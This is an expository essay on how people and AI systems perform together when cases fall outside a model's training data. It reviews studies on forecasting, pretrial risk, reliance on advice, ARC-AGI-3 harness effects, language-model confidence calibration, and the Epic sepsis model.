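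Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed gain can be small. It is at most (δ·(1 − r²) − γ)² / Var(φ_AI). With r = 0.8, δ = 0.25, γ = 0.05, and a variance of 1 for both the truth and the AI's forecasts, this bound is 0.0016. The person's own squared error would be 0.36, so the guaranteed improvement is less than half a percent. The actual improvement may be much larger.

Byun and Wilder prove that a person who meets the same bound can also use the AI safely for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay for an experiment. All these results compare the team with the person alone, so they do not show that the team would beat the AI.

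### Error correlations in real forecasts

Byun and Wilder measured error correlations on two collections of forecasts. They used 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench, with 7,383 human forecasts. The other collection, TESS, is a set of 43 social science survey experiments whose effect sizes people had predicted. The AI forecasts came from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, language models from 2025.

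Human and AI errors were positively correlated, at 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on TESS. Compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone, a cautious combination of human and AI forecasts left the squared error unchanged at 0.154 on ForecastBench and lowered it by less than 3% on TESS.

The ForecastBench correlation may be unreliable. The unadjusted human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% to every question would score no worse than 0.25. Expert forecasters should not do that badly, so there may be a problem with the forecasts or how they were matched to outcomes. The TESS figure looks more believable and is much less discouraging.

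The researchers also tried to make the AI's errors more independent by changing its instructions. Only one of 12 attempts produced a negative correlation. In that attempt, on TESS, telling the model to go against typical forecasters moved the correlation from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the combined forecast improved because the model's mistakes differed from the human ones. Its error was about 6% below that of the human forecasts alone.

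Byun and Wilder's final test is the closest to the problem of unfamiliar inputs. They found the best weights for combining human and AI forecasts on all topics but one, then applied those weights to the remaining topic. These borrowed weights did worse than weights fitted to the topic itself on two of the four ForecastBench topics and seven of the ten TESS topics. Some differences were tiny, but on experiments about immigration attitudes, the borrowed weights produced about six times the squared error (0.00294 against 0.00047). On one ForecastBench topic, closing prices, the borrowed weights did much better, perhaps because they were fitted to more data.

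People would benefit from being able to predict such failures. Byun and Wilder tracked how the relation between human and AI forecasts changed from topic to topic, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Large changes sometimes coincided with large differences in error on ForecastBench, but not consistently on TESS. A team that has learned how far to trust its AI on some topics may therefore have to learn this again for a new topic.

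### Do people add the most on unfamiliar cases?

People are arguably most useful on unfamiliar cases, because on familiar ones the AI may be so accurate that they have little to correct. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies found a benefit from AI advice mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have done well by always following it.

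In the psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken leg" example, a formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely overrule the prediction without using statistics, because the formula has no input for broken legs.

The worked example supports this too. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, the AI is wrong and the person right on 8% of familiar cases and about 34% of unfamiliar ones. A team that picked the correct answer whenever either member had it would score 98% on familiar cases, 8 points above the better member, and 89% on unfamiliar ones, 14 points above the better member. Working together could therefore help more on unfamiliar cases, even though the actual team does worse there than the person alone.

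Some older evidence from image recognition also supports this. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) ranked images by how hard they were for machines. Machine accuracy fell steeply as the images got harder, while human accuracy followed the ranking much less closely. Many images that the machines misclassified were evidently not very hard for people.

For the argument to hold in practice, the person must first be accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong, which is a stronger requirement than being accurate on unfamiliar cases in general. In the worked example, suppose the person still scores 75% on unfamiliar cases but only 50% on those the AI gets wrong. The person must then be right on about 95% of the cases the AI gets right, so even someone who never gave up a correct answer could not do noticeably better with the AI than without it.

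Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, which left little for people to correct. Where the AI had low confidence, people working alone scored 28.4% and the AI 37.7%, so the cases that were hard for the AI were even harder for people. Low confidence is not the same as unfamiliarity, so this does not refute the argument. But it shows that a case being hard for an AI is not enough reason to expect a person to do better.

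The person's advantage should also have an identifiable reason. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* lists possible reasons from earlier work, including access to different information and a different model of the world. A doctor who can examine the patient has information that an image model lacks, but a moderator who reads the same text as a language model, and learned from similar text, may have no extra information. As models improve, their errors could become less independent of people's. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that some image models trained on very large datasets made mistakes more like people's than standard models did, although a substantial gap remained.

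Finally, the person has to keep their correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. In the worked example with independent errors, when the AI is wrong, the person is right 75% of the time before seeing its advice and 40% afterwards. Shi and colleagues saw a comparable drop when they showed people up to three candidate answers from an AI, in random order and without its confidence. On questions that the AI got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. On questions that the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. If the AI's answers caused most of it, the person's knowledge is more useful when they form their own answer before seeing the AI's, or when the AI passes the case on without giving an answer.

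## Do people notice when a case is unfamiliar to the AI?

The worked example assumed that a person follows the AI's advice as readily on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones. Someone who noticed that a case was unfamiliar to the AI might follow its wrong advice less often, and the team's performance would then fall less.

People find it hard to notice when a case is unfamiliar to the AI because few users know what its training data contain. For example, 22-year-old defendants are common in court, so nobody would think such a case odd unless they knew that the model had learned only from older defendants. Users may still become suspicious when the AI's answer looks wrong to them, but that depends on how well they can judge the case themselves.

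### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu and colleagues ran the same experiment on three collections of records. ICPSR, the pretrial data described earlier, covers 40,551 defendants who might be rearrested before trial or fail to appear in court. COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. BIOS contains 205,360 short biographies from the web, and the task is to say whether the person is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

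For each dataset, they trained a simple linear model on part of the age or length range and treated the rest as unfamiliar. The unfamiliar cases were people under 25 in ICPSR, people under 26 in COMPAS, and biographies shorter than 281 characters in BIOS. They chose these cut-offs to make the model's accuracy drop as much as possible, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to the effect of a typical shift.

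Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and split into six groups of 216. Everyone judged 10 cases that were familiar to the AI and 10 that were not. One group had no help from the AI. Two groups saw the AI's predictions and explanations only while practising. The other three also saw the predictions while judging the 20 cases.

Static explanations coloured the details or words that counted for or against the prediction. Interactive explanations also let people change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction responded. One practice-only group had static explanations and the other had interactive ones. Of the three groups with predictions throughout, one always had static explanations, one always had interactive explanations, and one switched from interactive to static after practising.

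The table gives the accuracy of the group without AI and the AI's accuracy on the cases that this group saw. The AI's accuracy on the whole pool of test cases was slightly different.

| | People alone, familiar | AI alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar | AI alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR (defendants) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS (defendants) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
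| BIOS (biographies) | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI did worse on the unfamiliar cases in all three tasks. People did about 5 points worse on the young defendants but about 5 points better on the short biographies. So cases outside a model's training range can be harder or easier for people.

On familiar cases, every group did significantly worse than the AI in all three tasks. The gap was mostly smaller on unfamiliar cases. A few groups judging defendants scored slightly above the AI there, but never by a statistically significant margin, and on biographies every group stayed clearly below it. Liu and colleagues had expected the groups to do better on unfamiliar cases, because they thought people would be better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

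People can close the gap with the AI simply because the AI gets worse. In ICPSR, people who never saw the AI's predictions were 7.5 points less accurate than the AI on familiar cases but 0.9 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones, even though their own accuracy fell too. In both defendant tasks, no form of assistance significantly changed people's accuracy on familiar or unfamiliar cases. The AI's predictions did help with biographies, and usually with short ones too.

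### Does less agreement mean that people noticed?

Liu and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of cases where a person's answer matched the AI's. In ICPSR, agreement was about 10 percentage points lower for young defendants, and people matched fewer of the AI's wrong predictions in every group. The researchers concluded that people seemed to recognise that the AI was more likely to be wrong about young defendants.

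I would be cautious here, except that the data themselves supply the objection: agreement also fell in the ICPSR group that had no AI.

This group never saw the model's advice, so its members could not have grown suspicious of it. Their answers matched the model's less often on young defendants because their own judgments of those cases differed from its predictions.

The COMPAS results suggest the same thing. Agreement fell significantly in all three groups that judged the cases without seeing the predictions, but in only one of the three groups that saw them. If anything, seeing the predictions seems to have kept people agreeing with them. This evidence is only suggestive because Liu and colleagues tested each group separately. A proper test of noticing would check whether agreement falls further among people who see the predictions than among those who don't.

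Agreement will drop somewhat when the person and the AI both become less accurate. On a task with two answers and independent errors, a person who is right 60.9% of the time and an AI that is right 68.4% of the time will agree on 54.0% of cases. If the person's accuracy falls to 55.9% and the AI's to 55.0%, they will agree on 50.6%. That 3.4-point decrease accounts for about a third of the 10-point drop in ICPSR.

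Shared cues may explain the rest. On familiar defendants, people matched the AI's wrong predictions about as often as its correct ones, which suggests that they and the model were weighing much the same facts. Asked which details had influenced them most, ICPSR participants largely named the ones that best predicted the outcome, such as an earlier failure to appear in court. Young defendants have had less time to build up a record, so these cues may have been less useful for judging them.

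On biographies, people agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse, but the rise was less than 4 points and significant in only one group. They agreed with more of the AI's correct predictions on short biographies, while their agreement with its wrong ones mostly stayed the same.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to confidence. In a pilot study, 15 students felt surer about professions than about defendants. A very short text may leave people unsure and inclined to accept the AI's answer, while a longer one may give them the confidence to overrule it even when it is right. This fits the agreement figures but is harder to reconcile with the accuracy figures, because people working alone did better on the short biographies. They would have to have felt least sure about the cases they were best at, which is possible, but a small pilot is weak evidence for it.

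The pilot is more informative about what makes people disagree with an AI. Participants tended to disagree when its explanation clashed with their intuition. The model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would keep to the terms of release (someone facing a serious charge may have more reason to behave), but one participant thought it should be a sign of the opposite. A person could raise this objection about a defendant of any age, so it has no bearing on whether the model learned from similar defendants.

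Interactive explanations have the same limitation. A participant could drag the age slider from 40 down to 20 and see the prediction change, but nothing showed that the model had no data on 20-year-olds. People were no more accurate with interactive explanations than with static ones. In ICPSR, the group that had interactive explanations throughout agreed with more wrong predictions than any other group, though the difference from the static group was not significant. People judging defendants still rated the AI's help as more useful when the explanations were interactive. Liu and colleagues suggest that a future interface could show how similar a case is to the training data.

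### A result in the opposite direction

In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied how much people rely on a model under covariate shift. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that, surprisingly, people in that study relied on the AI more on out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate. In the ICPSR data, by contrast, agreement was lower on out-of-distribution cases.

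One known difference between the two studies, noted by Liu and colleagues, is that Chiang and Yin studied people who knew about the shift. On its own, this makes the result more puzzling, because knowing about the shift should make people more careful.

Relying more on the AI in unfamiliar cases is less puzzling if people compare the AI with themselves. Suppose someone thinks that the AI is right 85% of the time on familiar cases and that they are right 80% of the time. On a strange new case, they lower their estimate to 70% for the AI and 55% for themselves. The AI's lead has grown from 5 points to 15, so relying on it more is reasonable if both estimates are right. Learning that a case is unfamiliar to the AI doesn't make a person better at it. This is a conjecture about Chiang and Yin's participants, but it resembles the explanation that Liu and colleagues give for the short biographies.

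The two results may also be compatible, because agreement with the AI can fall while reliance on it rises. Suppose a person's first answer matches the AI's on 70 of 100 familiar cases, and they switch to the AI's answer on 10 of the other 30, or a third. They end up agreeing on 80 cases. On 100 unfamiliar cases, their first answer matches on only 50, and they switch on 20 of the other 50, or 40%. They end up agreeing on 70. A researcher who measured reliance by counting matching answers would report less of it on unfamiliar cases, while one who counted switches would report more.

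Either way, designers cannot assume that people will become more careful by themselves when a model meets unfamiliar cases.

### Judging a model by how often it agrees

People who never find out whether an AI was right still form an opinion of it. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people do this by assuming their own confident answers are correct and judging the model by how often it agrees with those answers.

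The task was to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again, based on 22 facts such as both people's ages and how attractive that person found the date. For each of 30 pairs, people made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer.

Lu and Yin first ran a pilot with 315 people to find cases on which most people felt sure and at least 80% gave the same answer. This majority answer was sometimes wrong. They used 20 such cases for the first part of the experiment and created three models, which agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Participants received no feedback on accuracy. The level of agreement in the first 20 cases significantly affected how willing people were to follow the model in the last 10.

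This is a sensible way to judge a model when one's own confident answers are mostly right. Let q be the person's accuracy on the cases they feel sure about, and p the AI's accuracy on the same cases. With two possible answers and independent errors, they agree on a share of

p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

If the person and the AI are each right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of cases. If a shift lowers the AI's accuracy to 55% and the person stays at 90%, they agree on only 54%, and the person has good reason to trust the AI less.

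But agreement also drops when the person, rather than the AI, gets worse. If the AI stays at 90% and the person falls to 60% while feeling just as sure, they agree on 58% of cases. To the person, this looks almost the same as the AI's failure, so they will probably trust the AI less even though they now need it more.

Errors that the person and the AI share are even harder to detect. Suppose both have learned to put too much weight on attractiveness, then move to an event where people care more about shared interests. They will make wrong predictions and agree on nearly all of them. Lu and Yin warn of this risk and of the opposite one, that people will ignore a model whose strengths would make up for their own weaknesses.

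Unfamiliar cases may also be too rare to change anyone's impression of the AI. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, and agreement is 82% on familiar cases and 54% on unfamiliar ones, overall agreement is 79%. Few people would notice that this is 3 points lower than on familiar cases alone. They might not even count the unfamiliar cases if they feel unsure about them.

Another experiment by Lu and Yin varied how sure people felt when they agreed and when they disagreed with the model. If people had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, disagreeing with it on other cases they felt sure about lowered their reliance on it. If they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt unsure about, such disagreements did not change their reliance.

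In another experiment, Lu and Yin told people how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%. Their reliance then depended mostly on this figure, and no longer on how much they agreed with the model. This may be a particular problem when the data change. If a hospital tells its doctors that a model is 90% accurate, based on familiar patients, they may pay less attention to their own disagreements with it, which could be their only sign that the patients have changed.

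### When the advice gets worse partway through

People might notice a run of obvious mistakes even if they would miss a single unfamiliar case. Lai and colleagues mention that they once used a version of their model to report toxic comments on a Reddit forum, and that the moderators asked them to turn it off because it flagged too many harmless ones. The moderators could see each mistake by reading the comment, but people can't check a prediction about what a defendant will do next year that way.

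Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied a controlled version of this. Their 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out, or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. In the first session, they judged 216 images without help. In the second, one to nine days later, they judged the images with advice that the researchers had generated but presented as an AI's. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% of the time in the next three blocks, and 90% again in the last three.

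The images were no stranger when the AI's advice got worse, so the study did not test unfamiliar inputs. It is closer to the case of the hospital whose X-rays look normal to a radiologist but carry a misleading letter in the corner. People could detect the change only from the AI's mistakes.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often someone calls fake pictures fake with how often they call real ones fake. A d′ of 0 means guessing. Someone who favours neither answer is right about 69% of the time at a d′ of 1 and about 84% of the time at a d′ of 2. Participants averaged 0.95 without advice and about 2.0 with good advice. Their average fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 when the advice worsened and returned to 2.0 when it recovered.

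They therefore still did better with the worsening advice than they had alone. The published counts help explain why. People accepted 86% of correct advice and 45% of wrong advice, and in the first session they had been right on about 66% of images, whether or not the later advice was right. Under the formula for the gain from advice, people with these rates would benefit as long as the AI was right more than about 39% of the time, and it was right more often than that even in the worst block.

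This result is more encouraging than the worked example, but it probably overstates how often people catch an AI's mistakes. Participants had practised by the second session, which would have raised their scores anyway. The false advice was also random, so it was no more likely to appear on images that people found difficult. A real model's mistakes tend to overlap with people's, as in the study by Shi and colleagues, and people catch fewer of them.

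Peters and Scharlau asked participants five times how much they trusted and distrusted the advice, but their paper contradicts itself about the results. According to the abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse. The results section and conclusion report the reverse. In a Paderborn University press release, *AI study shows*, Peters also describes a loss of trust. Yet the signs of the coefficients in the paper's tables seem to fit the abstract. A loss of trust is more plausible and matches most earlier research, but this paper is weak evidence for it.

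Trust ratings changed noticeably only after the blocks in which the advice was 60% and 45% accurate, not after the block at 75%. They stayed at their new level when the advice's accuracy recovered, even though people's performance returned to where it had been. Reported trust was therefore a poor guide to how people used the advice.

If people barely notice when the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 75% over 24 images, they will probably miss the drop when unfamiliar cases are mixed in with familiar ones. In the worked example, the AI's overall accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, and the extra mistakes did not come in a row.

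Peters and Scharlau also tested whether making people sceptical from the start helps. They told everyone that the AI was generally good but sometimes wrong. They also told one group that the AI's errors could be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide even when the errors were not obvious, and that people should decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The instruction made hardly any difference. The sceptical group accepted 44% of wrong advice and 85% of correct advice, compared with 46% and 86% in the other group. Its d′ improved by 0.85 between sessions, compared with 0.89 in the other group, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The only clear difference was that the sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice. The benefit the researchers expected appeared in only one of the experiment's four versions, which used shapes in the laboratory. People given a general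 instruction like this learn that some advice will be wrong, but get no help in working out which.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

Morey and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested 450 nursing students and 12 nurses with AI predictions about patients. Participants did 53–67% better when the predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are not comparable with the accuracy figures above, because a share of correct answers cannot fall by more than 100%. Despite their clinical training, participants did not discount the misleading predictions nearly enough to keep their performance from falling.

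Joint activity testing measures how people and an AI perform together on cases ranging from those the AI handles well to those it handles badly. An average over typical cases would hide this range.

Misleading predictions are an imperfect stand-in for unfamiliar inputs, because models also err on familiar patients and are sometimes right about unfamiliar ones. A patient who is unfamiliar to the model may also look unusual to the nurse, who might then trust the prediction less, or rely on it more because she feels less sure herself. To separate these effects, testers would have to record both how unfamiliar each patient was to the model and whether its prediction was right.

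## What changes when the AI is a general-purpose language model?

Testers can record how unfamiliar a case is to a model only if they know which cases it learned from. Liu and colleagues could call every defendant under 25 unfamiliar because they had chosen the training data themselves. Nobody outside the developer can do this for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, because most of its training text is undisclosed. The developer trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

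Even a complete list of the training text would not settle whether an input is out of distribution, because the answer depends on whether familiarity is judged by wording or by topic. Almost any long question is new as a string of words, even though the training text almost always mentions its topic somewhere.

The cases met in use are just as hard to pin down. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, start from the usual way of scoring a model f, which assumes a fixed distribution of questions p(x):

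performance = Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A language model has no fixed set of tasks, so h(x|f), the distribution of questions that people choose to give that particular model, replaces p(x). People choose questions partly by what they believe the model can do, so if they are mistaken, they can end up giving it more questions that it cannot answer.

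A business owner who wants a model to answer client emails will find no standard test for her emails. Byun and Wilder's bound also requires a minimum link between the AI's answers and the truth, which she has no basis for assuming.

### Substitutes for "unfamiliar"

Researchers who cannot inspect a model's training data write questions that the data probably covers poorly. They can ask about rare facts, such as the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century botanist. But they have to guess how often each fact appears in text they have never seen, and the person working with the model probably doesn't know the answer either.

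Questions about events after the training cutoff, the date when the training text ends, are more certain to fall outside the training data. Some of these questions are cases of concept shift, where the wording stays the same but the correct answer changes, as with "Who is the prime minister?" But a model with web search may look the answer up, and the next version will have a later cutoff.

Researchers also alter well-known problems. In an old puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time, which takes seven crossings. If the boat can hold all of them at once, one crossing is enough, but a model that learned the standard solution may still answer seven. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites work by Yan and colleagues in which leading models lost more than 60% of their performance on elementary reasoning problems after a subtle change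 to one condition. If the altered problems were no harder than the originals, this looks like shortcut learning, with the familiar wording as the cue. The figure describes models from 2025 or earlier and may not hold for current ones. Altered problems probably mislead users more than any other kind of unfamiliar input, because they look like problems that the model handles well.

The remaining approach is to invent a new kind of task. This comes closest to testing whether a model can handle something its training did not prepare it for, but the task stays new only until developers have seen it.

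### A boundary that moved within six months

The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles that most people find easy and that need no specialist knowledge. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024. Some later systems with higher scores did extra training on each puzzle during the test, which makes it harder to separate training data from test cases.

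*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the third version, ARC-AGI-3, as the first major format change since 2019. It consists of small grid games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out.

The score is higher for AIs that learn faster. *Schema* (2026) explains that each completed level earns (h/a)², capped at 1.15, where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. Later levels count for more. An AI that finished every level using ten times as many actions as the baseline would score 1%, so a very low score can mean that the AI learned slowly or not at all.

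*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

That figure comes from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves, and this one treats every developer's models alike. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write down. With another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between the two Standard scores, 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large rise.

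At its highest effort setting, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. The model and the games were the same, so about 36 points of what looked like difficulty with unfamiliar tasks came from how the harness preserved earlier work.

These results show that a model can succeed on a game absent from its training data if it can learn the rules while playing. They are much weaker evidence of how it would handle a doctor's question about an unusual patient. In a game, the model sees the result of every move and can learn from a wrong guess with little harm, whereas the doctor gets one answer and may wait weeks to find out whether it was right. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. The format was also less new by September because developers could study 25 public games, although the 55 games used for these scores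 remained unreleased.

The test also leaves out the human partner. Someone who learned in March that models fail at such games would have been badly out of date by September, and users can't tell from a model's score which of their own tasks it has also improved at.

### What people infer from a few answers

Most users learn what a model can do by trying it. They see how it answers one question and form expectations about how it will answer others. Vafa and colleagues call this the human generalization function. To study it, they asked people to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

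Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers used a program to find pairs that would. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. When BERT compared a pair that changed people's beliefs with one that did not, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. People evidently generalise in fairly regular ways. BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from failures, since the average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

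These regular habits can still mislead people. People who saw a model solve a problem about income and saving became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. But Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, failed the arithmetic even though it solved the economics problem.

A more capable model can serve its user worse if the user overestimates what it can do. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, and its user asks it only arithmetic questions. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Its user assumes it can do all mathematics and asks equal numbers of all three types of question. Model A answers every question correctly, while model B answers two-thirds of them correctly.

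Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in real models by comparing the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold with the actual answers of eight models. They scored each model from 0 to 1, giving wrong answers more weight to represent a more cautious user. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for a user who relies on a model when it seems more than 50% likely to be right, but worst (0.379) for one who requires 99%. They conclude that larger models can give users false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

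The evidence for that ranking is weak. At the 99% level, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, each was based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the comparison had no margins of error. The scores at that level depend almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. They imply that people would give each model, strong or weak, roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

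### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people use and judge an assistant as it moves between tasks it does well and tasks it does badly. Their 240 participants did ten trials each of checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. A script made the "AI" right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. On each trial, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

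People carried some of their optimism from one task to the next, such as from the picture questions to the grammar task. Participants whose final estimate on one task was 10 points higher than another participant's started the next task with an estimate about 3 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. Good performance on one task is some evidence that a system is well made, and a person with no other information could reasonably rely on that evidence. The carry-over does harm when performance on the two tasks is unrelated, or when the assistant happens to do best on the task the person tries first.

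Experience on the new task should then correct the mistake, but participants moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The rule's prescribed change in belief after trial t is

(y − b) / (S + t)

where b is the current belief, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S measures how firmly the person held their initial belief. The researchers worked out S from people's own statements about how one right or wrong answer would change their minds. With b = 0.70 and S = 9, a wrong answer on the first trial should lower the belief by 7 points, to 63%. At the rate that people actually showed, it would fall by about 3.6 points.

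This matters because people who believed more strongly in the AI's accuracy handed it more decisions, while those more confident in their own ability handed it fewer. Participants also got better feedback than most users do, since they saw the correct answer every time. Someone planning a real trip, for example, may never learn that a better route existed.

### Consultants and a task chosen to defeat GPT-4

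In the best-known experiment on this problem, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2023). They call the boundary of AI's abilities jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. On 18 product-development tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with the model completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers than those without it.

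Another 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the conclusion. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and the files.

| | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the argument (1–10) |
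|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and advice on using it | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants with the AI were wrong more often, but graders who did not know the correct answer found their arguments more coherent, even among the wrong recommendations. A manager reading the reports would therefore have had little chance of catching the errors from the writing style. The group that received advice on prompting did worst, though its gap from the other GPT-4 group could be due to chance.

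The experiment shows that skilled people can lose accuracy by using a language model on familiar work, but it cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 failed. One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs* recounts how hard it was to find one. It is also unclear whether the task was unfamiliar to the model. Business cases are common in published text, and GPT-4 may have failed because it had trouble combining the interviews with the figures.

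No one seems to have published a replication of the study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues using models from 2025 or 2026. They note that a new model may be able to do any given task that an earlier one could not, so the drop in accuracy they found is a result about GPT-4 as it was in spring 2023. A replication would need a new task that the current model fails at but consultants can still solve without it.

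A newer experiment suggests that people still accept many wrong answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with advice from a model that was right 60% of the time. When the advice came with explanations from a language model, people agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. This form of help produced the best result of those tested and was the only one with which people outperformed the model. The study did not deliberately use unfamiliar questions, so it cannot count as a replication.

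### Does stated confidence fall on unfamiliar questions?

A user who cannot tell which questions a model handles well can ask it how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the reply is just more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. It also cites earlier evidence that a model's assessment of its own answers gets worse under distribution shift, even when that assessment is informative on familiar questions.

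*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small language models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities that a model computes for its next words separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better. A user who reads only the reply therefore misses some of the information the model contains about likely errors.

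Larger models can also misjudge how likely they are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unknowable. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence correctly. With four options per question, that baseline would state 25% confidence each time and score 0.19, while a model that was right 70% of the time but always claimed certainty would score 0.30. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The overall score combines all the questions, so it does not measure how far confidence drops on the unknowable ones.

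A model might also become more cautious after failing at a new kind of task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this by giving models a record of their successes and failures. All remained overconfident after repeated failures, though some, particularly Claude models, became much less so. Someone has to supply that record, but users often do not know whether the model has failed on an unfamiliar question.

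## What has happened in hospitals and on roads?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the training data or knew in advance which of the AI's answers were wrong. When a system fails in a hospital or on a road, investigators have to work out afterwards what happened and whether the cases were unfamiliar to the model. The evidence often fits more than one explanation.

### A sepsis score that missed two-thirds of cases

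Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the health-record company Epic Systems released a model that uses a patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 7% of which involved sepsis. They reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

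Michigan Medicine sent alerts at a score of 6 or higher, which was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Fierce Healthcare reports that at that threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all patients.

In 1,000 hospital stays with these rates, 70 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag about 23 of them and miss 47. It would also flag about 158 patients without sepsis, so only about one alert in eight would be correct. Nothing on the screen would distinguish the missed patients from unflagged patients without sepsis.

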